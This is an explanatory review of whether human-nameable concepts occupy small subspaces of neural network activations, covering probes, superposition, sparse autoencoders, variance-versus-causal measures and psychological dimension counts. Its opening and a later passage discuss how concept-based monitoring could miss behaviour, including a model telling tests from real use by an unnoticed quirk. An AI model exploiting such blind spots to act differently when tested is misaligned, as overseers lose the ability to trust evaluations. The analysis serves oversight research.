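# Do human-relevant concepts occupy small subspaces of model representations, and does it matter for oversight?

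## What does it mean for concepts to occupy a small subspace?

A neural network converts each input into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. In a large language model, each list has thousands of entries. Human judgements of the same material are often far simpler. As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline recount in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), psychologists have asked people since the 1950s to rate words on scales such as soft–hard or kind–cruel, and ratings on dozens of these scales reduce to about three dimensions with surprisingly little loss. If people use only a handful of dimensions where networks use thousands, the concepts people care about may occupy only a small part of a network's representations, and the rest may represent something else.

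This matters for oversight, in which people, or tools acting for them, check what a model is doing and why, in time to correct it. One way to check is to look inside the model for signs of things people can name, such as deception or an awareness of being tested. This covers only the concepts someone has listed, which is enough if they account for nearly everything that shapes the model's behaviour. If they account for only a small part of what shapes it, an overseer can get a reassuring result from a model whose behaviour depends on something nobody thought to list.

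The answer depends largely on what "small" means. The word has at least four meanings in this literature, and a set of concepts can be small in one sense and very large in another.

### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every earlier layer, and each layer reads from it with a linear map and adds its result back. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because the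 reading and writing are linear, rotating the whole space and the weights to match would give a model that behaves identically. Individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no special reason to be meaningful, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

A direction is a vector of length one. The projection of an activation *h* on a direction *v* is the dot product *v·h*, which measures how strongly the feature associated with *v* is present. Kozlowski and colleagues built a kind–cruel direction from the vectors a model stores for each word before any processing. They took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled each difference to length one and averaged the results. Across 28 such scales, words' projections on the directions correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

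A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding scaled copies of some given directions, and its rank is the number of dimensions it has. Two directions that don't lie on the same line span a plane, which has rank 2. Adding a third direction that lies in that plane leaves the rank at 2.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one property from activations. A successful probe shows that a simple reader can extract the information, but not that the model uses it or that the probe found the intended property. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) warns that probes for true statements may pick up features that are only correlated with truth, and documents one such feature, the statement's polarity. A probe may also fail because researchers trained it on the wrong property. In one experiment on a network trained on moves in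 the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to show how much depends on the choice of feature.

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction *v* by changing the activation *h* and observing the output. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction, which gives *h + αv*, or ablate the direction by removing the activation's component along it, which gives *h − (v·h)v*.

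### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

These tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent features of their input as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized its current form. Under this hypothesis, if features are present with strengths *x₁, x₂, x₃, …*, the activation is the sum *x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …*, where each *w* is one feature's direction.

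Lee and colleagues separate a weak version of the claim, that some features are represented as single directions, from a strong version, that all are. Many examples support the weak version, but it is so loose that almost nothing could refute it. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no single "day" direction. This matters little for the size of the subspace, since a concept may need only two or three dimensions instead of one.

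A layer with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *d*. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated it in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

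When directions overlap, reading one feature picks up traces of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number line. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores the difference *h = f₁ − f₂*. A positive *h* means that *f₁* is present, and a negative *h* means that *f₂* is. This rule fails only when both features are present and cancel. If each feature appears 1 percent of the time, independently, the rule recovers 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A linear probe would therefore find only a moderate signal for a feature that the next layer of the network could read almost perfectly.

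Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to undo superposition by rebuilding activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary, though no SAE rebuilds them exactly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the result to a vocabulary, with a total number of words (the dictionary size) and a maximum number of words per description. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own then takes a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel half of the first. So a good vocabulary tends to keep "tree" and "sidewalk" separate. The theory predicts that small dictionaries should contain features that survive in larger ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger SAE,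 up to 131,000 entries.

That is decent evidence that SAEs find something stable, but it doesn't show that they find what the network uses. Good reconstruction is a poor guide to either. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, where two common types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but matched only 3 of the directions.

### Four measures of size

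Researchers can measure how much of a model's activations a set of directions for human concepts takes up in any of the following ways.

| Measure | What it gives | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | The number of independent dimensions the concepts span | "These 500 concepts need only 40 dimensions" |
| Variance share | The fraction of the total variation in activations that falls within a subspace, or that a set of directions explains | "The concepts explain 7 percent of the variance" |
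| Concepts active at once | How many directions it takes to describe one activation | "A typical activation uses 25 of 10,000" |
| Causal share | The fraction of an effect on the output that remains when only one part of the activation is changed | "Changing this part alone gives two thirds of the effect" |

Strict rank is nearly useless on real data because a little noise makes almost any set of directions independent. Researchers instead find the principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and count how many are needed to account for, say, 90 percent of the variance. A smoother count is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the variances along the principal directions. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and *d* when the variance is spread equally across all *d* directions.

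To interpret a share of variance, we need to know which variance it refers to. Kozlowski and colleagues found that three components account for between 40 and 55 percent of the variance in the language models' word positions on the 28 scales. Those scales can span at most 28 dimensions, while the vectors have over a thousand. The finding doesn't show how much of the vectors' own variance the scales cover, which could be very little.

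Causal share also depends on which effect is measured, because a part of the activation that is causally sufficient for one behaviour can be far from sufficient for another. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, compressed the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to see how many dimensions different tasks need. About six were enough to estimate how uncertain the model was about the next word, but reproducing its full set of next-word probabilities took hundreds.

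### A small variance share with all of the effect

Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, *x* with standard deviation 10 and *y* with standard deviation 1, and the output depends only on *y*. The variances are 100 and 1, so *y* accounts for 1/101 of the total, or about 1 percent. Yet ablating *y* removes all of the activation's effect on the output, because *x* has none. The participation ratio is 1.02, so by that measure the activation is practically one-dimensional, but that dimension is *x* rather than *y*.

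Real models can look rather like this. Quemy found that two of the 768 dimensions at GPT-2's last layer account for 90 percent of the variance but almost none of the function. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance preserved 99 percent of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is effectively choosing among, from 29 to 269. Quemy also pushed activations by equal amounts along different directions and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved. The shift averaged 6.0 units along the directions the output was most sensitive to, 0.56 along random directions and 0.12 along those with the most variance.

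*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports an even worse collapse in GPT-2 when only eight dimensions, with about 95 percent of the variance, are kept. It proposes that a direction's importance is its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. This formula fits the two-number example exactly (100 × 0 for *x*, 1 × 1 for *y*), but the paper's application of it to GPT-2 is less convincing. The paper finds sensitivity roughly uniform across GPT-2's dimensions, which would make importance just as concentrated as variance and leave the collapse unexplained. Quemy's finding that the high-variance directions are unusually inert explains the collapse better.

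GPT-2 is an extreme case, and the toy example oversimplifies even GPT-2. Pythia-70m, another of the six models Quemy tested, spreads its variance widely, while the Qwen models concentrate theirs in the middle layers. All six needed 70 to 90 percent of their dimensions to stay within 5 percent of normal perplexity. In GPT-2, *y* therefore corresponds to several hundred directions that together hold a small share of the variance and are needed mostly for rare words.

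Variance can also mislead in less lopsided cases. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both matter equally to the output, but the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one around 5 percent. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines the variance a feature explains as the fraction accounted for by regressing the activations on the feature's values, a calculation that doesn't involve the output. This bias is a concern for oversight because many properties worth monitoring, such as whether a plan is deceptive, are presumably hard to compute.

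Low variance is not a sign of importance. A third number in the example could have a standard deviation of 0.1, and so a hundredth of the variance of *y*, without affecting the output.

### Simple activations that fill the whole space

Suppose 10,000 concepts each have a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and 25 of them are active on any one input, each with strength 1.

Twenty-five directions describe each activation completely, but those directions change from input to input, and over many inputs the activations spread through all 1,000 dimensions. The best fixed subspace of 25 dimensions captures only about 4 percent of the variance, and reaching 90 percent takes more than 800 dimensions. So the representation has full rank and no small linear subspace describes it, even though few concepts are active at once.

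The active concepts can be read from such an activation, but with some errors. Two random directions here overlap by about 0.03, and a lower bound from Shi and colleagues implies that no arrangement of 10,000 directions could overlap appreciably less on average. Projecting the activation onto one concept's direction gives about 1 if the concept is active and about 0 if it is not, with an error of around 0.16 from the other active concepts. A cut-off at 0.5 detects practically all of the 25 active concepts and gives about eight false positives among the 9,975 inactive ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives the width needed to read features in general. To recover every feature to a fixed accuracy, a linear readout needs a width that grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, while a nonlinear method needs width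 only in proportion to that number. In both cases, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a real instance of the pattern, the J-space. The J-space is a set of activations built from word-linked directions. About 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, although together they may span the entire residual stream. The name misled one commenter in a forum discussion of the work, *a global workspace in language models*, who at first took the J-space for a linear subspace. The commenter then pointed out that, as a linear space, it is just the residual stream.

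The same arithmetic undermines an obvious test for illegible content, which is to subtract the part of a representation assigned to named concepts and check the remainder. Content is legible here if people can name or recognise what it stands for. Suppose people can name 5,000 of the 10,000 concepts. The named directions span all 1,000 dimensions, so projecting an activation onto their span returns the whole activation and leaves a remainder of zero, even though a dozen of the 25 concepts active on a typical input have no name. Even 1,000 named concepts would be enough to produce this misleading result. To find the unnamed concepts, a method has to identify which few directions make up each activation, and it can do that correctly only if its dictionary includes the unnamed concepts' directions.

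### What chance gives, and why one concept always looks small

A percentage of variance is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random subspace of *k* dimensions holds *k/d* of the variance on average, however unevenly the variance is distributed. This is because the variance shares of *d* perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each holds 1/*d* on average if the directions are chosen at random. For example, a random 50-dimensional subspace of a 5,000-dimensional model holds 1 percent of the variance on average. If 50 concept directions hold 5 percent, that is five times the average for a random subspace.

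The baseline applies only to subspaces chosen in advance. Methods that pick the best few directions for each activation would exceed it even if the directions were meaningless. In the example with 10,000 random directions, a fixed random subspace of 25 dimensions holds 2.5 percent of a random vector's squared length on average, while the span of the 25 directions that best match that vector holds about a fifth. A fair comparison would let such a method choose in the same way from an equally large dictionary of meaningless directions.

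A single concept is almost bound to occupy a small part of a model's representation space. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, one direction holds 0.02 percent of the variance by chance, and a concept that varied twenty times more than that would still hold only half a percent. So a finding that truthfulness or sentiment lies along one direction is evidence about how the model encodes that concept, but not about whether human concepts as a whole occupy a small part of the space, because the same result would appear even if human concepts filled every dimension.

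Whether concepts occupy a small subspace depends on how the rank of the whole set grows as concepts are added. If each concept added an independent direction, the rank would easily reach the width of the model, since languages have tens of thousands of words. If the concepts share directions, the rank levels off early. Perpendicular concepts are unsurprising, as Lee and colleagues note, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Overlap is more surprising, and Kozlowski and colleagues found it among their 28 scales. When they steered a word along one scale, the model's answers shifted on other scales in proportion to how closely the directions aligned. For example, making "winter" more beautiful also made it kinder. These scales cover only 28 adjectival contrasts, and it is a much larger claim that the rest of human vocabulary overlaps to the same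 degree.

### Which concepts count as human-relevant

A concept can be relevant to people because it predicts their judgements, because they have a name for it, or because it matters for safety. Studies tend to use only one of these criteria but refer to human concepts in general.

Choosing dimensions by how well they predict people's ratings gives the shortest list, because a few dimensions can account for a great many ratings. These dimensions don't have to match concepts that anyone had in mind. For example, researchers found three dimensions in word ratings and gave them their usual labels, evaluation, potency and activity, but raters didn't need to have those concepts.

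Counting every concept that has a name gives a far longer list, as long as the dictionary and longer if phrases count, but it still leaves some things out. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors considered defining a "feature" as a "human-understandable concept" but rejected that definition because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that no one yet understands.

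The concepts that matter for safety only partly overlap with those that have names or predict human judgements. The Golden Gate Bridge has a name and a well-documented direction in one language model, but hardly any overseer needs to track it. A model might also tell tests from real use by a formatting quirk that its developers never noticed. That quirk would have no dictionary entry and predict no human judgement, but it would matter a great deal to the developers.

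## How many dimensions do human judgements need?

Psychologists have counted the dimensions behind people's judgements since the 1950s, and their counts range from 2 to 268. Nearly all of these counts are ranks. Some of the variation reflects real differences between the things being judged, such as faces and words, but much of it comes from how researchers collected and analysed the judgements.

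### Maps, scales and lookalikes

The oldest method, multidimensional scaling, turns similarity judgements into distances between points. Warren Torgerson set it out in 1952, and in 1962 Roger Shepard extended it to data in which only the order of the dissimilarities is meaningful. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kypridemou, 2018) describes the usual procedure. People rate the dissimilarity of every pair of items. A program then places the items in a space with a given number of dimensions, so that the distances between them match the average ratings as closely as possible.

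Dissimilarity ratings set a minimum number of dimensions needed to represent them. Three items with dissimilarities of 3, 4 and 7 fit on a line, but with 3, 4 and 5 they form a triangle and need a plane. Four equally dissimilar items need three dimensions, because they form a tetrahedron. A set of *m* items never needs more than *m* − 1 dimensions, so a study with few items can't find many dimensions, even if its participants use many to make their judgements.

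Real ratings contain errors and never fit a few dimensions exactly. Researchers run the program with one dimension, then two, then three, and judge when adding more hardly improves the fit. Sometimes they use two dimensions just to draw a map, and the number isn't an estimate of how many the judgements need. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, for example, 16 people searched for the odd object in an array, and the researchers used the reciprocal of the search time as the distance between two objects. They then drew a two-dimensional map from the distances between all 496 pairs of 32 objects. Rotating such a map leaves every distance unchanged, so its axes are as arbitrary as the coordinates of the residual stream.

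Charles Osgood and his colleagues started from scales instead of pairs. They used factor analysis, which looks for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. If words that people rate as good also tend to be rated as kind and clean, one factor can summarise all three scales. This gave them three factors, or dimensions, of word ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

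This result has held up well, but it depends on which scales the researchers supply. If no scale measures whether a thing is edible, no factor for food can emerge. A single scale about food wouldn't be enough either, because factor analysis extracts the variation that scales share and leaves out what is unique to one scale. Three is therefore the number of broad themes in a set of adjective ratings, and the meanings of the words have considerably more dimensions.

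In *An empirical estimate of the dimensionality of face space*, Pincus and Suchow estimated the number of dimensions in face space without mapping it. They relied on the fact that most people have unrelated lookalikes, which can be close only if the space has few dimensions. A ball's volume grows as its radius raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so a ball with 0.76 times the radius of another has about 6 percent of its volume in 10 dimensions and about a trillionth in 100. If faces evenly filled a 100-dimensional space, practically nobody would have a neighbour that close. Pincus and Suchow measured how different a face looks from its nearest neighbour compared with a random face, and got a ratio of 0.76, with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 0.79, from which they inferred 7 to 12 dimensions.

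A count of dimensions based on neighbouring points can be lower than the rank. For example, points along a coiled wire have neighbours in only one dimension, although the coil takes up three. If faces lie on a curved surface of 7 to 12 dimensions, a linear method might need many more dimensions to contain that surface.

### The odd-one-out task

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, avoided choosing scales. They showed online workers unlabelled photographs of three objects and asked which was least like the other two. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine. The researchers used 1,854 objects and collected 1.45 million usable answers, covering about 0.13 percent of all possible triplets.

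Their model gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, for how strongly it has each of several unnamed properties. The similarity *S*ᵢⱼ of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that people keep *i* and *j* together and reject *k* is

P(*i*, *j*) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)]

A tomato, a glass of milk and a fire engine can each be described by three numbers, for food, redness and metal. With invented values, the tomato is (1.5, 1, 0), the milk is (1.5, 0, 0) and the fire engine is (0, 1.2, 1).

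| Pair kept together | Similarity *S* | exp(*S*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 9.49 | 69% |
| Tomato and fire engine | 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 3.32 | 24% |
| Milk and fire engine | 0 | 1 | 7% |

The fire engine is the most likely odd one out. Removing the redness dimension raises its probability from 69 to 83 percent. It remains the most likely answer, so a model without redness would score just as well on this triplet if we only counted correct guesses. The metal dimension has no effect, because neither of the other objects has any metal. Under this rule, a property that belonged to only one of the 1,854 objects could never show up in the data.

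To fit the model, Zheng and colleagues searched for the lists that maximized the probability of the observed answers, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers. A dimension remains only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. They started with 90 dimensions, set the size of the penalty by checking predictions on answers they had held back, and discarded every dimension whose average value fell below 0.02, which left 49. In a 2020 follow-up with 1.46 million answers, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues also found 49.

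The model picked the right odd one out 63.7 percent of the time on new triplets. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and because people disagree with one another, no model could have exceeded about 67.3 percent. With 49 dimensions, the model therefore achieved about 89 percent of the possible improvement over guessing. When the researchers refitted the model 11 times from different random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions each time, but only about 39 of them had a close match between any two fits.

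Far fewer dimensions apply to any one object. The median object has values above zero on 14 dimensions. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the 2020 follow-up, notes that six to eleven dimensions per object were enough for 95 to 99 percent of the model's performance. Those six to eleven differ from object to object, and the rank of the whole representation is several times larger than the number active for any one object.

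### Why the count changes

The amount of data has the clearest influence on the number of dimensions. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, extended the collection to 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. Before extending it, they fitted the model to subsets of the original answers and extrapolated, predicting about 66.5 dimensions with 4.5 to 5 million answers and a plateau near 67.5. The model fitted to the full collection had 66 dimensions.

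That is a good prediction, and it suggests that this procedure has extracted nearly all the information available from random triplets of these objects. Many of the 66 dimensions resemble the original 49. Others split an old dimension in two, for example into "plant-related" and "green", or narrow it, as with "dessert" where the smaller model had "food". Overall accuracy didn't improve (64.1 percent, against 64.6 for the original), but the larger model was better at predicting similarity within a category, such as among animals or among vehicles, in seven of eight separate datasets.

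The method of analysis matters about as much. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) fitted the same 4.7 million answers with 35 dimensions. They reduced the answers to a table of similarities, based on how often people kept each pair together, and chose the number of dimensions that best predicted hidden entries in the table. Their model was right on 63.97 percent of new triplets, almost as many as the 64.12 percent for the 66-dimensional model.

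Part of the difference probably comes from how they hid the entries. If a table has few dimensions, the visible entries can determine the hidden ones exactly, and a model with too many dimensions passes the test as easily as one with the right number. Mahner and colleagues thin out the table before they start to avoid counting too many dimensions, but this presumably also makes weak dimensions harder to detect.

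Changing the penalty can have an even larger effect. The original penalty pushes every value towards zero. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an assumption that separates whether a property applies to an object from how strongly it applies. On about 1.5 million answers about objects, VICE needed 44 dimensions on average, compared with 52 for the original method. For 36 foods, it needed 5 rather than 16, with practically the same accuracy. VICE also drops any dimension that doesn't clearly apply to more than five objects, which sensibly guards against noise but leaves rare properties uncounted.

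*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduces the published object embedding further, keeping only the principal directions needed to hold 95 percent of the variance. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the odd-one-out task to 600 photographs of materials that differ in properties such as gloss or texture, and reports 36 dimensions from over 1.8 million judgements.

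| What people judged | Task | Dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Ratings between opposites | 3 | Osgood and colleagues |
| Faces | Differences between lookalikes and random pairs | 7–12 | Pincus and Suchow |
| 92 images of faces, bodies and objects | Arranging by similarity | 2 | Mahner and colleagues |
| 120 varied images | Rating pairs | 6 | Mahner and colleagues |
| 120 animal images | Rating pairs | 10 | Mahner and colleagues |
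| 36 foods | Odd one out | 5 or 16 | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| 2,372 adjectives | Odd one out | 21 or 22 | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| 600 photographs of materials | Odd one out | 36 | *Core dimensions of human material perception* |
| 1,854 objects, about 1.5 million answers | Odd one out | 44, 49 or 52 | Muttenthaler and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues |
| 1,854 objects, 4.7 million answers | Odd one out | 35 or 66 | Mahner and colleagues; Hebart and colleagues |
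| 8,647 words | Free association | 268 | Mahner and colleagues |

The 120 animals needed more dimensions than the 120 varied images, even though animals are more alike. This is probably because, when a set contains both dogs and lorries, the ratings mostly reflect the difference between dogs and lorries, and hardly reflect the finer differences among dogs. The same thing would happen with random triplets. If a tenth of the objects are animals, only one triplet in a thousand contains three of them, and most of the others provide little information about how one animal differs from another. So the 35 or 66 dimensions for objects in general can't include everything that people would use if they compared only animals, then only tools, and so on.

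The number of dimensions found in judgements of words varies greatly with the task. Ratings on scales between opposites gave 3 dimensions, odd-one-out judgements of adjectives gave 21 or 22, and free association gave 268. In the free association task, over 90,000 people saw a cue word and wrote down three words it brought to mind. The 268 dimensions predict separate ratings of how pleasant words are, with a correlation of 0.84, so they contain something close to Osgood's evaluation factor. They also contain much that his scales didn't measure, such as whether a word relates to alcoholic drinks. The three sets of words differ in size and type, so the task can't explain the whole difference. But *What does perceived similarity measure?* compared eight similarity tasks directly and found that they fall into three types that capture different information, one of which reflects mainly visual features.

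Pooling many people's answers also hides dimensions. When Hebart and colleagues repeated triplets to the same person, that person gave the same answer about 86 percent of the time, whereas different people agreed about 68 percent of the time. The 86 percent is probably too high, since the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some people will have remembered their answers. Even so, individuals seem to judge in consistent ways that a model of the average person treats as noise.

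The low counts still reflect heavy overlap among the properties people can name. Zheng and colleagues compared their 49 dimensions with an earlier collection of 5,929 properties that people had listed for 638 objects. Given one object that has a property and one that lacks it, the dimensions rank the two correctly about 90 percent of the time for the median property. A few dozen dimensions can therefore predict much about thousands of properties. But the counts don't put an upper limit on how many distinctions people represent. A count of 35 or 66 dimensions is enough to predict the average person's choices among these objects to a certain accuracy, and people may represent any number of further distinctions that they have no reason to use in this task.

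### Thousands of dimensions in visual cortex

Brain recordings suggest that people's visual responses to pictures have many dimensions. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for a limit to the number of dimensions in these responses and didn't find one. They used brain scans of eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes several times. The scans recorded activity at 12,000 to 18,000 points in each person's visual cortex.

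Noise is the main problem for such a count, because random fluctuations fill every available dimension and can inflate it. The researchers compared the responses to the first and second showings of each picture. They used seven eighths of the pictures to find directions along which the two sets of responses varied together, then scored each direction by how much the responses varied together along it for the remaining eighth. Noise differs from one showing to the next, so a direction that contains only noise scores zero on average. When they shuffled the pictures 5,000 times, the average score did fall to zero, and the real scores were about ten times higher than the shuffled data could plausibly produce.

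The reliable variance declined smoothly across thousands of dimensions, roughly following a power law in which the variance of the *k*th dimension was proportional to *k* to the power of −1.6. People share much of this structure. Using 766 pictures that all eight people had seen, the researchers rotated one person's responses to line up with another's and found hundreds of shared dimensions. When they matched the brains by anatomy alone, they could detect only about ten.

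Both sorts of finding can be true if the variance follows a power law of this kind. If the power law held exactly over 10,000 dimensions, the first 10 would contain 82 percent of the reliable variance and the first 26 would contain 90 percent. The participation ratio would be about 4.5. The representation would therefore be low-dimensional when measured by variance, even though all 10,000 dimensions contained a reliable signal.

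Similarity judgements are much closer to the first kind of measurement. A dimension along which objects barely differ has little effect on how similar they seem, so it rarely changes which of three objects is the odd one out. Disagreement between people easily hides this small effect. Standard comparisons between brains have the same weakness. Gauthaman and colleagues correlated two people's tables of similarities between pictures, then cut one person's data down to 10 dimensions and found that the correlation hardly changed. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) reports that image networks can be reduced to fewer than 10 dimensions with little effect on their measured similarity to the brain. Given this weakness, that could happen even if the discarded dimensions had close counterparts in the brain.

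The two kinds of dimension also overlap. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses the dimensions from the odd-one-out task to predict brain responses to pictures of objects. If the 66 dimensions coincided with the 66 largest in visual cortex, which is a generous assumption, they would account for about 94 percent of the reliable variance under the same power law, but would be less than 1 percent of the dimensions.

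It is less clear that the small dimensions matter. A reliable response, like a successful probe, shows that information is present but not that anything uses it. Gauthaman and colleagues argue that because people share these dimensions, the whole spectrum must contribute to how the brain represents what people see. The sharing makes it unlikely that the dimensions are an accident of one person's wiring, but two brains could also share a by-product of how visual systems process images. A frontal region that responded only weakly to pictures showed a similar pattern of decline, which is a little awkward for their argument. The researchers acknowledge that their method is linear and that a curved description might need fewer dimensions, as with the coiled wire. They also can't rule out other long-tailed distributions, though that would matter less because the signal would still extend across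 thousands of dimensions.

No one knows what most of these dimensions represent, either. The first few are easy to interpret, and track whether a picture contains people, food or text. For the later visual areas, Gauthaman and colleagues predict that the small dimensions represent finer properties, such as an object's material, its three-dimensional shape or the composition of a scene. They could detect those dimensions only by averaging over hundreds or thousands at a time. The averages show that the group contains a signal, but they don't isolate any single dimension that a person could look at and name.

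## How much of an image model predicts human judgements?

An image network typically represents a picture with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how many dimensions of such a representation they needed to predict people's judgements. For similarity ratings, they needed 10 to 20 out of 4,096. The same method gives the same result when there are no human ratings to predict, so this finding is not strong evidence for a small human-relevant subspace.

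### From 4,096 features to about 20

Jha and colleagues used VGG-19, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and took the 4,096 features it computes just before its output. The human ratings came from an earlier study by Peterson and colleagues, in which about ten people rated the similarity of each pair of pictures from 0 to 10. There were six sets of 120 pictures.

If *F*ᵢ is the list of features for picture *i*, multiplying it by a matrix *W* with *k* rows leaves *k* numbers. The predicted similarity of two pictures is the dot product of these shorter lists:

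*ŝ*ᵢⱼ = (*WF*ᵢ) · (*WF*ⱼ)

The researchers left the network unchanged and trained only *W*, minimizing the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on large weights. They measured the fit on held-out data. Because *W* is linear, it can only select and mix what the network already represents, and the subspace it picks out has at most *k* dimensions.

They tried values of *k* from 1 to 64, and the fit stopped improving much after 10 to 20. Six dimensions explained 60 percent of the variance in the animal ratings. The most important of these separated mammals from other animals. With *k* = 2, the pictures formed two clusters, primates and everything else, and with *k* = 6 there were also clusters of birds, rodents, wild cats and grazing animals.

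| Pictures | All 4,096 features, unchanged | All 4,096 features, reweighted | 64 learned dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 74% | 64% |
| Vehicles | 51% | 58% | 57% |
| Mixed | 37% | 54% | 50% |
| Furniture | 19% | 35% | 33% |
| Fruits | 27% | 36% | 30% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 34% | 30% |

The table gives the share of variance in the ratings that each method explained. Peterson and colleagues' earlier method, in the middle column, keeps every feature and gives each its own weight. It did better than the 64 dimensions on all six sets, so the small subspace contains most of what the features can predict, but not all. For fruits and vegetables, the fit levelled off at only 30 percent, perhaps because the ratings are noisy or because people judge these foods by something this network doesn't represent in a linearly readable form.

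The comparison with 4,096 is also a little unfair, since 120 pictures can span at most 120 dimensions, however many features describe them. To check whether the small number of pictures explained the result, Jha and colleagues used up to 1,920 pictures per category and replaced the human ratings with the network's own similarities, computed from all 4,096 features. The fit still levelled off at 10 to 20 dimensions. This rules out the number of pictures as the explanation, but it also weakens the conclusion about people, because human similarities whose fit levels off at 20 dimensions could likewise come from a much larger representation.

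The likely reason, as in the comparisons between brains, is that directions with little variance hardly affect similarities. Suppose the activations are centred on zero and vary independently along each principal direction. A direction with variance λ then contributes λ² to the variance of the dot products, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance contributes a hundredth as much. If the variance of the *k*th direction were proportional to 1/*k*, it would take about 1,700 of the 4,096 directions to account for 90 percent of the variance in the activations, but only six for 90 percent of the variance in the similarities.

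The method sometimes gives a higher number. When Jha and colleagues applied it to ratings of words, using 300-dimensional word vectors, the fit kept improving up to at least 50 to 100 dimensions.

About 50 people sorted each of 10,000 small photographs into ten classes, such as cat or truck. Eight dimensions of another network, ResNet-18, predicted their choices about as well as all 512. But eight is only one fewer than the most a linear classifier with ten classes ever needs, because its predictions depend only on the differences between ten scores.

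*Discovering the perceptual space of natural sounds from similarity judgments* (Hicks, Medina and McDermott, 2024) reports a similar result for hearing. Hicks and colleagues asked 213 people to pick the odd one out of three short recordings of sound textures, then fitted a linear projection of features from sound-recognition networks to predict the answers. Accuracy peaked after only a few dimensions, well below the 68 percent ceiling set by how consistently people answered. Because earlier work had shown that synthesising a realistic texture takes many dimensions, Hicks and colleagues suggest that similarity judgements may draw on a poorer representation than the one people use to tell sounds apart.

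### Different features for different categories

A few dimensions that are enough for one set of pictures may not be the right ones for another. Jha and colleagues found that projections trained on one set poorly predicted human judgements of the others. A single projection trained on all six sets predicted judgements well for animals, vehicles and the mixed set, but fruits, vegetables and furniture needed separate dimensions.

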